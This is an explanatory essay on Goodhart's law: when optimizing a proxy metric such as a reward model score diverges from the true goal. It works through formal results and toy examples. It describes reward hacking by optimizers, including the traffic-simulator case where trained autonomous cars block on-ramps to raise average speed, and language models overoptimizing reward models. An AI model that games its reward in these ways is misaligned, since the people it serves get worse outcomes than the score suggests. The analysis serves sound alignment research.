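# When Optimizing a Proxy Metric Diverges from the Goal, and When It Is Safe

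## What does it mean for a proxy to diverge from its goal?

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that people or machines optimize in place of a goal they cannot measure. For example, universities rank researchers by citations because they cannot count good ideas, and companies train chatbots on predicted approval because they have no formula for a helpful answer. Raising the proxy often raises the goal too, but sometimes the goal stalls or ends up lower than it would have been without any optimization. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have worked out conditions for each of these outcomes, which are easier to follow with a few symbols.

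A proxy M equals its goal G plus an error ξ (the Greek letter xi), or M = G + ξ in the notation of *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024). A school that wants its pupils to understand mathematics cannot observe understanding directly, so it uses exam scores as a proxy. A pupil whose understanding deserves 60 points, but who scores 68 because two of the questions were in her practice paper, has an error of +8. A pupil who scores 5 points too low after sleeping badly has an error of −5. These errors may average out to zero across the whole school, but they will not among the top scorers, because lucky pupils are more likely to be top scorers.

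The standard example in machine learning is the reward model. Developers of language models want helpful and accurate answers, but having people check answers is slow and costs money. So the developers train a second model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and optimize the language model's answers for the score it gives. OpenAI, which has trained its models this way, concedes that human preferences can also miss what matters, so even a reward model that predicted them perfectly might be only a proxy for helpfulness and accuracy.

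G is hard to study in this setting because nobody can observe it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" standard in place of G. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They could then measure both M and the stand-in for G for every answer.

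According to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, the economist Charles Goodhart said at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975 that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers rely on it for control. He called this a "throwaway remark". In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following Keith Hoskin, gave Goodhart's law the wording most people now know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

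Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sorted the reasons the relationship between proxy and goal collapses into four types. In the regressional type, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In the extremal type, selection reaches a region where the relationship that held in ordinary conditions breaks down. In the causal type, someone intervenes to set a variable instead of selecting cases where it is already high. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises the metric without teaching students anything. In the adversarial type, other people exploit the metric to pursue their own goals. Fronsdal (2024), in *A Model of Goodhart's Law*, argues that this type is not a separate mechanism because an adversary works through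 the other three, which seems right. The list helps people spot trouble, but they can't use it to calculate how much of the goal a given amount of optimization will sacrifice.

### Before and after optimization

That calculation starts from two distributions. The reference distribution, P, describes outcomes before anyone optimizes, such as last year's exam scripts or the answers a language model writes by default. People built or tested the proxy on outcomes from P. Optimization moves probability toward outcomes with higher proxy scores, producing the optimized distribution, Q. The density ratio Q(x)/P(x) is how many times more likely an outcome x has become. Support shift is the movement of probability to outcomes that were rare or absent under P, where tests of the proxy give little evidence of its accuracy.

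*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds the reference distribution into its definition of a proxy. It takes a "base policy", meaning some ordinary way of behaving, and requires M to correlate positively with G over the situations and actions that this policy produces. This excludes trivial cases such as −G, which nobody would mistake for a proxy, although optimizing it would certainly lower G. The requirement is still weak, because M and G can differ by any amount in situations and actions that the base policy rarely produces.

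### Three models of optimization

"Optimizing" covers quite different procedures, and a theorem about one of them need not hold for the others.

The mildest procedure is to select among outcomes drawn from P. One version conditions on a high proxy score, keeping only outcomes with M above some threshold, as a college does when it admits the top 1% of applicants. The other version, best-of-n, draws n outcomes from P and keeps the one with the highest score. The two are similar, since the best of 100 draws is usually near the top 1%. Neither can produce an outcome that P rules out. Best-of-n also gives each outcome at most n chances to appear, so no outcome's density ratio relative to P can exceed n.

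To compare procedures, researchers usually measure how far Q has moved from P by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, the average log density ratio under Q:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · log[Q(x)/P(x)]

The divergence is zero only when Q equals P, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If a threshold keeps a fraction α of outcomes, each one kept becomes 1/α times as likely, so the divergence is log(1/α). Keeping the top 1% gives a divergence of 4.6 nats. Chi-squared divergence, the variance of the density ratio under P, is an alternative that penalizes large ratios more.

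For best-of-n with continuous scores, where ties have probability zero, the divergence is

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The formula can be derived by replacing each score with its quantile u under P, which is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n independent quantiles has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and because the uniform density is 1, this is also the density ratio. Its logarithm is log n + (n−1)·log u. Under the best-of-n distribution, log u averages −1/n, so the logarithm of the ratio averages log n − (n−1)/n. This gives 3.6 nats for best-of-100 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. Gao and colleagues went up to n = 60,000 and reached only about 10 nats, so moving far from P by selection takes a very large number of samples.

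*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence when outcomes are discrete, though many papers applied it to language models as though it were exact. With two equally likely outcomes, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proved that the formula is exact when scores are continuous and each outcome has its own score.

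A stronger optimizer chooses Q directly. It maximizes the average proxy score subject to a limit, KL(Q‖P) ≤ Δ. Mroueh gives the solution:

Q(x) ∝ P(x) · exp(M(x)/λ)

Here λ is a positive number, set small enough that the distribution uses the whole allowance Δ. Each extra point of proxy score multiplies an outcome's density ratio by e^(1/λ), with no cap of n, so a very high score can outweigh a very low reference probability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train a chatbot against a reward model, typically targets a distribution of this form, but it penalizes KL divergence instead of setting a hard limit.

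Under full maximization, the optimizer produces the outcome with the highest M, however improbable that outcome was under P. If its probability under P was zero, the KL divergence is infinite. Real optimizers fall short of full maximization, but it is the natural idealization of a very capable optimizer.

### Accounting for the gain

Since M = G + ξ holds for every outcome, it also holds for averages, under P and under Q alike. Writing E_P and E_Q for those averages and subtracting one equation from the other gives

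E_Q[G] − E_P[G] = (E_Q[M] − E_P[M]) − (E_Q[ξ] − E_P[ξ])

The gain in the goal equals the gain in the proxy minus the growth in mean error. This identity holds whenever the averages exist, regardless of independence, the shape of the distributions or what causes what.

Whoever runs the optimization can measure the proxy's gain but not the growth in error, so any guarantee about the goal has to bound that growth. A constant error does no harm. If examiners mark everybody ten points too generously, the mean error is ten both before and after selection, and the goal gains exactly as much as the proxy. But an average error of zero under P is not enough by itself to protect the goal, because Q may favor precisely the outcomes where the error is large.

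### Overoptimization and net harm

Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy still rises while the goal falls. Gao and colleagues observed it with their gold model, whose score first rose and later fell. Net harm is a stricter condition, in which the goal ends below its value before any optimization. By the identity, overoptimization begins when a further step adds more to mean error than to the mean proxy score, and net harm begins when the total growth in error exceeds the proxy's total gain. A school that has pushed exam preparation past the useful point may still have better-taught pupils than it had before, so it should cut back even though the preparation has helped overall.

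Laidlaw and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" only when optimizing a proxy leaves the true objective worse off than under the base policy. One of their cases is a traffic simulator with a few autonomous cars among human drivers. The goal is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with shorter commutes in ordinary driving. After training on the proxy without restraint, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps. Average speed rose because highway traffic flowed freely, but everyone behind the blockage waited indefinitely. The score on the true objective fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380 under the trained policy.

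Strathern's wording suggests another test, whether M still tracks G among the outcomes that survive selection, but this is a poor guide to harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) proved that when goal and error are jointly Gaussian and the goal has the larger variance, the correlation among survivors shrinks to zero as the threshold rises, but the average goal keeps growing without limit, a case they call benign. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. When the error is independent of the goal, much depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values decays more slowly than any exponential. All other distributions count as light-tailed.

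### A worked example with four outcomes

The following toy case is small enough to calculate by hand.

| Outcome | Reference probability | Proxy M | Goal G | Error ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0.199 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0.001 | 10 | −20 | 30 |

Under the reference distribution, the average proxy score is 0.5×1 + 0.3×2 + 0.199×3 + 0.001×10 = 1.707, and the average goal value is 0.5×1 + 0.3×2 + 0.199×3 − 0.001×20 = 1.677. The covariance of M and G is 0.428 and their variances are 0.677 and 1.079, so the correlation is 0.428/√(0.677×1.079), or about 0.50. A tester would probably report a much higher correlation, because there is a 74% chance that a sample of 300 outcomes doesn't include D, and the proxy matches the goal exactly on every other outcome.

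Now apply best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues give the probability that x wins as F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ, where F(x) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than x and F⁻(x) the chance that it scores strictly lower. The reasoning is that x wins when all n draws score at or below it, but not all of them below it. Here F is 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.999 for C and 1 for D. With n = 10:

- A wins with probability 0.5¹⁰ = 0.0010
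- B wins with probability 0.8¹⁰ − 0.5¹⁰ = 0.1064
- C wins with probability 0.999¹⁰ − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.8827
- D wins with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 0.00996

The expected goal is therefore 0.0010×1 + 0.1064×2 + 0.8827×3 − 0.00996×20 = 2.66. For general n, the same sum simplifies to 23×0.999ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ − 20.

| n | Probability of D | Mean proxy | Mean error | Mean goal | Exact KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
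| 1 | 0.001 | 1.71 | 0.03 | 1.68 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 2.96 | 0.30 | 2.66 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 3.67 | 2.86 | 0.81 | 1.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 7.43 | 18.97 | −11.54 | 4.30 |

The mean proxy score rises with every row of the table, but the goal peaks at n = 10. Early draws help because they replace A and B with C. That benefit fades quickly, since by the tenth draw the chance of still having nothing better than B is only 11%. Each extra draw also adds nearly 0.001 to the chance of D, which is 23 points worse than C, and this lowers the goal by about 0.023 points per draw. From the eleventh draw on, this loss exceeds the benefit. Between n = 11 and n = 59, the goal is falling but still above 1.677, so this is overoptimization without net harm. Net harm begins at n = 60. By the identity, the goal is down 0.87 at n = 100, because the proxy has gained 1.96 while the error has grown by 2.83.

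The size of D's error does not by itself determine whether extra draws lower the goal. If D were worth 4 instead of −20, the proxy would still overstate it by 6 points and mean error would still grow with n, but the goal would rise with every extra draw.

The other models of optimization give very different results on the same four outcomes. A threshold at M ≥ 3 keeps C and a little of D, for an average goal value of 2.89, which is higher than best-of-n reaches at any n. Among the outcomes it keeps, the correlation between proxy and goal is −1, and a threshold above 3 leaves only D. Maximization under a KL limit shifts probability to D much sooner than best-of-n does, because the exponential factor gives so much weight to D's score of 10. With λ = 2, the optimizer has moved only 0.25 nats from the reference distribution, but D already has a probability of 5.5% and the average goal value has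 dropped to 0.81. Best-of-2 and best-of-3, at 0.14 and 0.36 nats, raise the average goal value to 2.06 and 2.29. Full maximization always picks D, which has a proxy score of 10 and a goal value of −20.

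## When does a higher proxy score always mean a better outcome?

A higher proxy score always means a better outcome if G is a strictly increasing function of M across every outcome the optimizer can reach, whatever the size of the proxy's error. This is why extra draws always helped in the four-outcome example once D was worth 4, which made the highest-scoring outcome also the best. The relation must hold even on reachable outcomes where nobody has tested the proxy.

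Best-of-n uses nothing but the order of the scores. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), which trains a language model to imitate best-of-n, makes use of this. Its training objective stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the rewards, because each reward enters only through its rank among the original model's outputs. So if M and G rank outcomes identically, best-of-n on M keeps exactly the outcome that best-of-n on G would have kept, and the average goal value rises with n. Maximization under a KL limit does depend on the size of the scores, but a looser limit always moves probability from lower-scoring outcomes to higher-scoring ones, so the average goal value rises there too. (If G rises with M only on average, both procedures still raise the average goal value, though individual outcomes can disappoint.)

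### Choices under chance

Even when the proxy M and the goal G rank all outcomes the same way, maximizing the mean proxy score can lower the mean goal value if the results of actions are uncertain. Suppose G = √M, so each extra point of proxy is worth less than the one before. One action gives M = 50 for certain, and therefore G = 7.07. Another gives an even chance of M = 0 or M = 110, so its mean proxy score is 55 and its mean goal value is (0 + 10.49)/2 = 5.24. An optimizer that maximizes the mean proxy score takes the gamble, which lowers the mean goal value by 1.83. In the accounting identity, the proxy gains 5 points while the mean error grows by 6.83.

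Only a positive linear relation, G = aM + b with a > 0, ensures that ranking gambles by mean proxy score always gives the same order as ranking them by mean goal value. An outcome with a score m between 0 and 110 has the same mean proxy score as a gamble that gives a score of 110 with probability m/110 and 0 otherwise. The two must also have the same mean goal value, because otherwise a tiny change in the odds could give one option the higher mean M but the lower mean G. So G(m) = (m/110)·G(110) + (1 − m/110)·G(0), which is a straight line in m.

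This matters for reward models, because a person who picks the better of two answers doesn't show how much better it is. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show that an optimizer limited to preference data may fail to find an approximately optimal solution, even if the data are infinite and noiseless. They argue that this mainly harms robust strategies, such as backtracking partway through a chain of reasoning, and has much less effect on instruction-following or safety training. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm restricted to such comparisons can always select the most preferred language model. A model answers many different prompts, so choosing between models means weighing gains on some prompts against losses on others. If one model writes slightly nicer greetings and another gives far safer medical advice, comparisons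 record one win for each.

Noise in people's comparisons can help measure how much better one answer is than another. If people make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality, the rate of mistakes indicates the size of the gap. Developers usually fit reward models on an assumption of this kind, so the spacing of the scores is only as accurate as that assumption.

### Unhackable proxies

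In reinforcement learning the optimizer chooses a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Write M(π) and G(π) for the average total proxy and goal that a policy π achieves. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

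M(π) < M(π′) and G(π) > G(π′).

If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable. Ties don't make a proxy hackable, so one that gives every policy the same value is unhackable. Such a proxy is also useless, and Skalse and colleagues call it trivial.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (worth 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either always or never clean each room. If the robot can randomize, this proxy becomes hackable too. Cleaning only the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5, whereas always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1.

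Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. On any such set, a non-trivial proxy for a non-trivial goal is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies in the same order as the goal does. This result still applies if we consider only policies within some margin of the best score, or only nearly deterministic policies, because both sets contain open sets.

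The proof rests on linearity. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, on average, with later visits discounted. M(π) and G(π) are both linear functions of these counts, so each has a fixed direction of steepest increase. Call the directions m and g, and give both arrows length 1. If the angle θ between them isn't zero, take a small step along v = m − g. Then

m·v = 1 − cos θ > 0 and g·v = cos θ − 1 < 0,

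so the step raises the proxy and lowers the goal. An open set has room for such a step in every direction, and Skalse and colleagues show that some policy in the set produces the resulting visit counts. An unhackable proxy must therefore have m = g, which means that it orders all policies as the goal does.

Two reward functions can look different and still pass this test. For example, a designer can add a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Over a long run, the discounted bonuses cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state s₀. This method, called potential shaping, can reward a robot for each step toward the door without changing how any two policies compare.

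### Finite sets and learned world models

The argument relies on small changes in policy, which a finite set of policies doesn't allow. Skalse and colleagues proved that on a finite set, every goal has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that orders the policies differently from the goal, as long as at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs the stronger condition that the visit counts don't all lie on one line. If they do, every reward function steadily rises, steadily falls or stays flat along that line, so a non-trivial proxy can only copy the goal's order or reverse it.

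With that correction, the proof works by gradually turning the goal's reward function into its negative. At some point a strict ranking first becomes a tie, and the reward function at that point is a proxy that loses a distinction without reversing any. When the visit counts don't lie on one line, the path can avoid reward functions that tie all policies. The construction starts from the goal, so it isn't much use to someone who can't write the goal down. There may also be few possible simplifications. In an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that each achievable ordering allowed only one pair of policies to be tied without making all four equal.

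*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility result to systems that plan inside a learned world model, which predicts what each action will lead to. The reward may be exactly right while the predictions are wrong, and the proxy is the value a policy would have if the predictions were true. Value isn't linear in the predicted probabilities, so the paper compares the gradients of the predicted and real values with respect to the policy's action probabilities. Unless the two gradients point the same way, some small change to the policy raises the predicted value and lowers the real one. The paper proves that if they point the same way throughout an open set of policies, they do so everywhere, and both values rank all policies in the same order. So on any policy set containing an open set, a non-trivial world model either ranks every pair of policies correctly or ranks some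 pair backwards.

The existence result for finite sets doesn't carry over. The counterexample is harmless, though the paper presents this failure as bad news. Every possible world model puts the counterexample's three policies in the right order, so no differently ordered model exists.

More useful in practice is the paper's bound on how large a reversal can be. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between predicted and real next-state probabilities for any state and action. The model and reality cannot favor opposite policies by more than ε each as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1−γ), is at most

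H = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps, and a policy can earn at most 11 points in that time. The bound is tight, so at any longer horizon the guarantee fails for some pair of models with the same δ.

### What hackability leaves open

A hackable proxy ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the goal, but an optimizer does harm only if it moves from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues note that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts policies with low proxy scores and high goal values, even if no optimizer would visit them. For example, a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing score would rank that achievement too low.

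Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimizing a proxy makes the goal rise and then fall. They generated grid worlds, random environments and decision trees, drew pairs of random reward functions, and blended each pair to get proxies at various distances from the goal. They then optimized each proxy with increasing strength, which gave 30,400 data points. By the theorem, nearly all of these proxies must have been hackable, since random rewards seldom rank every policy in the same order, yet the goal rose and then fell in only 19.3% of cases. That figure isn't an estimate for real proxies, which people design or learn rather than draw at random. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which hand-built proxies led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

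One response is to compare fewer pairs of policies. The definition that Laidlaw and colleagues use compares only the proxy-maximizing policy with the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues, and proves that its repaired proxies satisfy it. But a policy can beat the base policy and still be far worse than the best one available.

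### Safe at the end point

If every policy that maximizes M also maximizes G, fully optimizing the proxy gives the best possible result, however badly the proxy ranks everything else. Suppose the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points to the owner, and the proxy gives 1 point for each. The proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen (worth 3). But a robot that maximizes it cleans all three rooms, which is also best for the owner. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) finds that most kinds of reward data leave the reward function ambiguous but still determine it well enough to recover optimal behavior. Noiseless comparisons are an exception in environments with chance, for the reason the √M example illustrates.

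The end-point condition does not prevent the outcome from getting worse during training. If a robot goes from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom, and then to cleaning everything, the goal's value goes from 3 to 2.5 to 5.5. Stopping training at the middle stage would leave the outcome worse than it was at the start.

Training may also never reach the end point, even when the proxy is the goal itself. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) studies policy gradient, a method that repeatedly adjusts a model's probabilities to raise average reward. In its setting, another output can share so many features with the best output that making one more likely also makes the other more likely. If that other output is poor and the reward function accurately gives it a low score, training can fail to make the best output likely. A proxy that wrongly gives the poor output a mediocre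 score avoids this failure.

### Safe on the way

To protect the goal during training, look at the direction in which the optimizer moves. If it follows the gradient of M in small steps, the goal changes at the rate

dG/dt = ∇G · ∇M,

so G rises for as long as this inner product stays positive. The two gradients can differ in length and direction, provided that the angle between them is below 90°. Nothing in this condition requires M and G to agree about policies away from the path.

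Karwowski and colleagues explain why checking the angle between the proxy and goal gradients once is not enough, even though both gradients are constant in the space of visit counts. Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so an optimizer that reaches one of these limits has to turn and continue along the boundary. An angle below 90° guarantees a rise in the goal only until the first turn.

For example, suppose a robot chooses separately whether to mop the floor and whether to vacuum at night. The proxy gives 2 points for mopping and 1 for vacuuming, but to the owner mopping is worth 1 point and vacuuming is worth −1.5 because of the noise. The inner product of the two sets of values is positive, at 2×1 − 1×1.5 = 0.5. Starting from a 50% chance of each, steepest ascent on the proxy raises the chance of mopping twice as fast as the chance of vacuuming, until mopping is certain and vacuuming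 has a probability of 75%. The goal has then risen from −0.25 to −0.125. Only the chance of vacuuming can still increase, so steepest ascent raises it to 100%, and the goal falls to −0.5, below where it started. The proxy rises throughout, from 1.5 to 2.75 to 3.

Turns in the optimization path do less damage when the angle between the proxy and the goal starts small. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating this angle from some direct evaluations of the goal, such as expert judgments, but a designer who relies on the gradient condition would need new evaluations each time the path turns.

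## What happens when the proxy leaves out something that matters?

A proxy can be accurate about everything it measures and still mislead because it leaves other things out. A school's exam results may accurately measure its pupils' mathematics but include nothing about their music or health. While the timetable has free hours, extra exam preparation doesn't reduce the time for other activities. Once the timetable is full, every extra hour has to replace another activity, and the exam results will look just as good if that activity is music.

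*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically. A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters to the goal. G is continuous and rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same. Each feature has a lower bound. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every feature. Once C(s) = 0, raising one feature therefore requires lowering another. The proxy M is continuous and strictly increasing in the features it includes, but it includes only some of them. The optimizer moves through feasible states, by any route, until M is as high as possible. The model has no randomness, so M and G are values of a single state, not averages.

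The paper's example is a recommender system with four features: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers optimize revenue and engagement quality. The goal value rose, leveled off and then fell. Optimizing any other pair of features also ended in a loss. If no feature can go below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a goal value of 20, while maximizing the sum of revenue and quality gives 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a goal value of 14.1.

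### Why omitted features fall to their lower bounds

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth (2026) gives a smaller example with two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. Neither can go below 0, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The goal is G = x + y, but beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is M = x. The error M − G is −y, which grows as y falls.

Suppose the optimizer has reached x = 4 and y = 2, which uses the whole budget (16 + 4 = 20). Lowering y to 1 leaves the proxy unchanged and frees 2 units of budget. Spending them on x raises x to log₂18, or about 4.17. So (4, 2) was not the proxy's maximum, and the optimizer can make the same trade whenever y is above 0.

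The general proof has the same steps. If some omitted feature is above its lower bound in a feasible state, lowering it slightly leaves M unchanged, because M doesn't depend on it, and reduces C, which increases in every feature. Since C is continuous, we can then slightly increase some feature that M does include while keeping the state feasible, and this raises M. A state that maximizes M must therefore have every omitted feature at its lower bound.

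Neth points out that this proof doesn't require the goal to increase in every feature. It also covers a proxy that shares no features with the goal and only correlates with it in ordinary conditions. For example, if the goal is G = x and the proxy is M = y, fully optimizing y drives x to its lower bound. The proof shows where optimization ends up, but not how long it takes to get there.

### Gains and losses in the two-feature example

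The best feasible state has x = y = log₂10 = 3.32, for a goal value of 6.64. The proxy is highest at y = 0 and x = log₂19 = 4.25, where the goal value is also 4.25. Whether moving there lowers the goal value depends on the starting state. The table assumes that the optimizer leaves y unchanged until it has used up the spare budget.

| | Starting from (3, 3) | Starting from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal at the start | 6 | 4 |
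| Goal when the spare budget runs out | 6.58, at (3.58, 3) | 6, at (4, 2) |
| Goal at the proxy's maximum | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Net change in the goal | −1.75 | +0.25 |

While there is spare budget, each extra point of x adds a point to the goal. After that, x can rise only if y falls, at a rate of 2ˣ⁻ʸ points of y per point of x. At (3.58, 3) the rate is 1.5, so the goal is already falling, and the rate reaches 19 by the end. If optimization starts from (3, 3), the goal is back to its initial value of 6 at (4, 2), and optimizing further leaves it lower than at the start. Raising the proxy from 4 to 4.25 lowers the goal by 1.75 points.

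Starting from (2, 2), overoptimization erases most of the earlier benefit, but full optimization is still slightly better than doing nothing.

### What compactness guarantees

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition under which optimizing an incomplete proxy always turns out badly. They require that for every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and G(s) ≥ u, ignoring the lower bounds, is compact, meaning that it is closed and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction either violates C(s) ≤ 0 or brings G(s) below u. The two-feature example satisfies the condition because neither feature can exceed log₂20, or about 4.32, so neither can make up for an unlimited fall in the other.

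They prove that compactness is equivalent to the following guarantee. For every incomplete proxy, every omitted feature and every level u, however low, there is a threshold such that if the omitted feature's lower bound is below it, fully optimizing the proxy ends with the goal at or below u.

If the lower bound on y in the two-feature example is b instead of 0, fully optimizing x gives G = log₂(20 − 2ᵇ) + b. This is 4.25 for b = 0, −5.68 for b = −10 and −95.68 for b = −100. Lowering b from 0 to −100 raises happiness (x) only from 4.25 to 4.32, while beauty (y) falls by 100 points.

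Diminishing returns are the usual reason why a goal satisfies compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as

(∂G/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is roughly how much the goal gains per unit of budget spent on that feature. Compactness holds if G and C are both sums of separate terms for each feature, every sensitivity shrinks toward zero as its feature grows, and the marginal cost of each feature stays above some positive minimum.

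Neth makes two objections to using compactness to explain when proxies fail. One is that the guarantee depends on lower bounds that may not be low enough. The example satisfies compactness, yet optimizing from (2, 2) leaves the goal higher than it was, because y can't fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell summarize their result as showing that optimizing an incomplete proxy leads to "arbitrarily low overall utility". Neth's objection seems decisive against that summary, because in any particular case each feature has a fixed lower bound, and the goal can't fall below its value when all the features are at those bounds.

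He also objects that compactness excludes every goal that is bounded below. If G never falls below some number m, then setting u = m includes every state with C(s) ≤ 0. That set isn't compact, since features can decrease without limit and still satisfy the constraint. For example, replace G = x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1. The new goal ranks all states exactly as before, so optimizing the proxy leads to the same mistakes, but compactness now fails. In fairness to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, no condition could guarantee arbitrarily low values for a goal that has a minimum. But optimizing a proxy can do serious harm even when the harm is bounded, and compactness doesn't help identify those cases.

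### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. One, Minimal Balance, holds if every feasible state that maximizes the goal has at least one omitted feature above its lower bound. Full proxy optimization puts all the omitted features at their lower bounds, so under this condition it must miss the best state. The two-feature example satisfies Minimal Balance because its best state has y = 3.32.

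Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature starts above its lower bound and every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. Fully optimizing the proxy must then cause net harm. In the example, the goal's highest value when y = 0 is 4.25, so a starting state of (3, 3), worth 6, satisfies Actual Balance, but (2, 2), worth 4, doesn't.

Both conditions require less structure in the goal than compactness does. Compactness still holds after a change of zero point or unit, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but other changes of scale can make it fail even if they preserve the ranking of states. Actual Balance depends only on how states compare with the starting state. Minimal Balance requires even less, since it depends only on which states are best. Someone who doubts that research quality has a numerical value can still judge that a department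 would be worse than it is today if it published huge numbers of trivial papers.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem about lower bounds shows where the optimizer will end up, and Actual Balance assumes that every such state is worse than the current one. The assumption is useful in practice because it gives people a definite question to ask about each thing their metric omits: if this fell as low as it could go, could any improvement in the metric make up for it?

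Neth measures the damage in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the highest feasible goal value minus the value at the proxy's maximum. In the example, this is 6.64 − 4.25, or 2.40 when calculated from unrounded values. Actual proxy loss is the starting value minus the value at the proxy's maximum, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). The ideal loss is also the most it would be worth spending to measure and maximize the goal directly. Measuring beauty is therefore worthwhile if it costs the equivalent of 1 point of G, but the proxy is the better choice if it costs 3. Calculating these losses takes more than a ranking of outcomes, because differences in goal value must be comparable with the cost of measurement.

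### When an omission is harmless

The loss in these examples comes from a binding trade-off, meaning the optimizer can raise the proxy further only by taking from an omitted feature. If x and y had separate budgets, with a limit of 4 on each, raising x from 3 to 4 would take nothing from y. An optimizer that doesn't waste resources would then raise the goal by 1 and stop. The theorem about lower bounds wouldn't apply, because it requires a shared budget.

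*Constructing Goodhart*, an informal essay, uses the old story of Soviet nail factories judged on the number of nails they made. The output's value depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Adding machines changes only the number, so the number of nails is a good guide to how many machines to install. A smaller mold produces more nails but also smaller ones, so the same metric is a bad guide to choosing molds. The essay calls a proxy a bottleneck if everything the optimizer can change affects the goal only through the proxy. A bottleneck is safe to optimize.

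The essay also argues that most working organizations start near the point where trade-offs begin, because managers have already made the improvements that nobody objects to. Pushing on one metric from there has to make something else worse. This can still raise the goal for a while, if the factory had been making too few nails of needlessly high quality. (A teacher who divides her hours between tested and untested work faces a similar trade-off.)

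An omission can be harmless even when raising one feature means lowering another. Neth's example has the constraint x + y ≤ 5, the goal G = x + 2y and the proxy M = y. With lower bounds of 0, optimizing the proxy gives x = 0 and y = 5. The omitted feature has fallen to its lower bound, as the theorem requires, but the goal is 10, its maximum. Each unit allocated to y adds 2 to the goal, while each unit allocated to x adds only 1, however large y already is, so the goal is highest when everything goes to y. Neither Minimal Balance nor compactness holds in this example.

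The choice of feature matters, though. With M = x, optimization ends at (5, 0), where the goal is 5. Starting from (1, 3), optimization therefore lowers the goal from 7 to 5.

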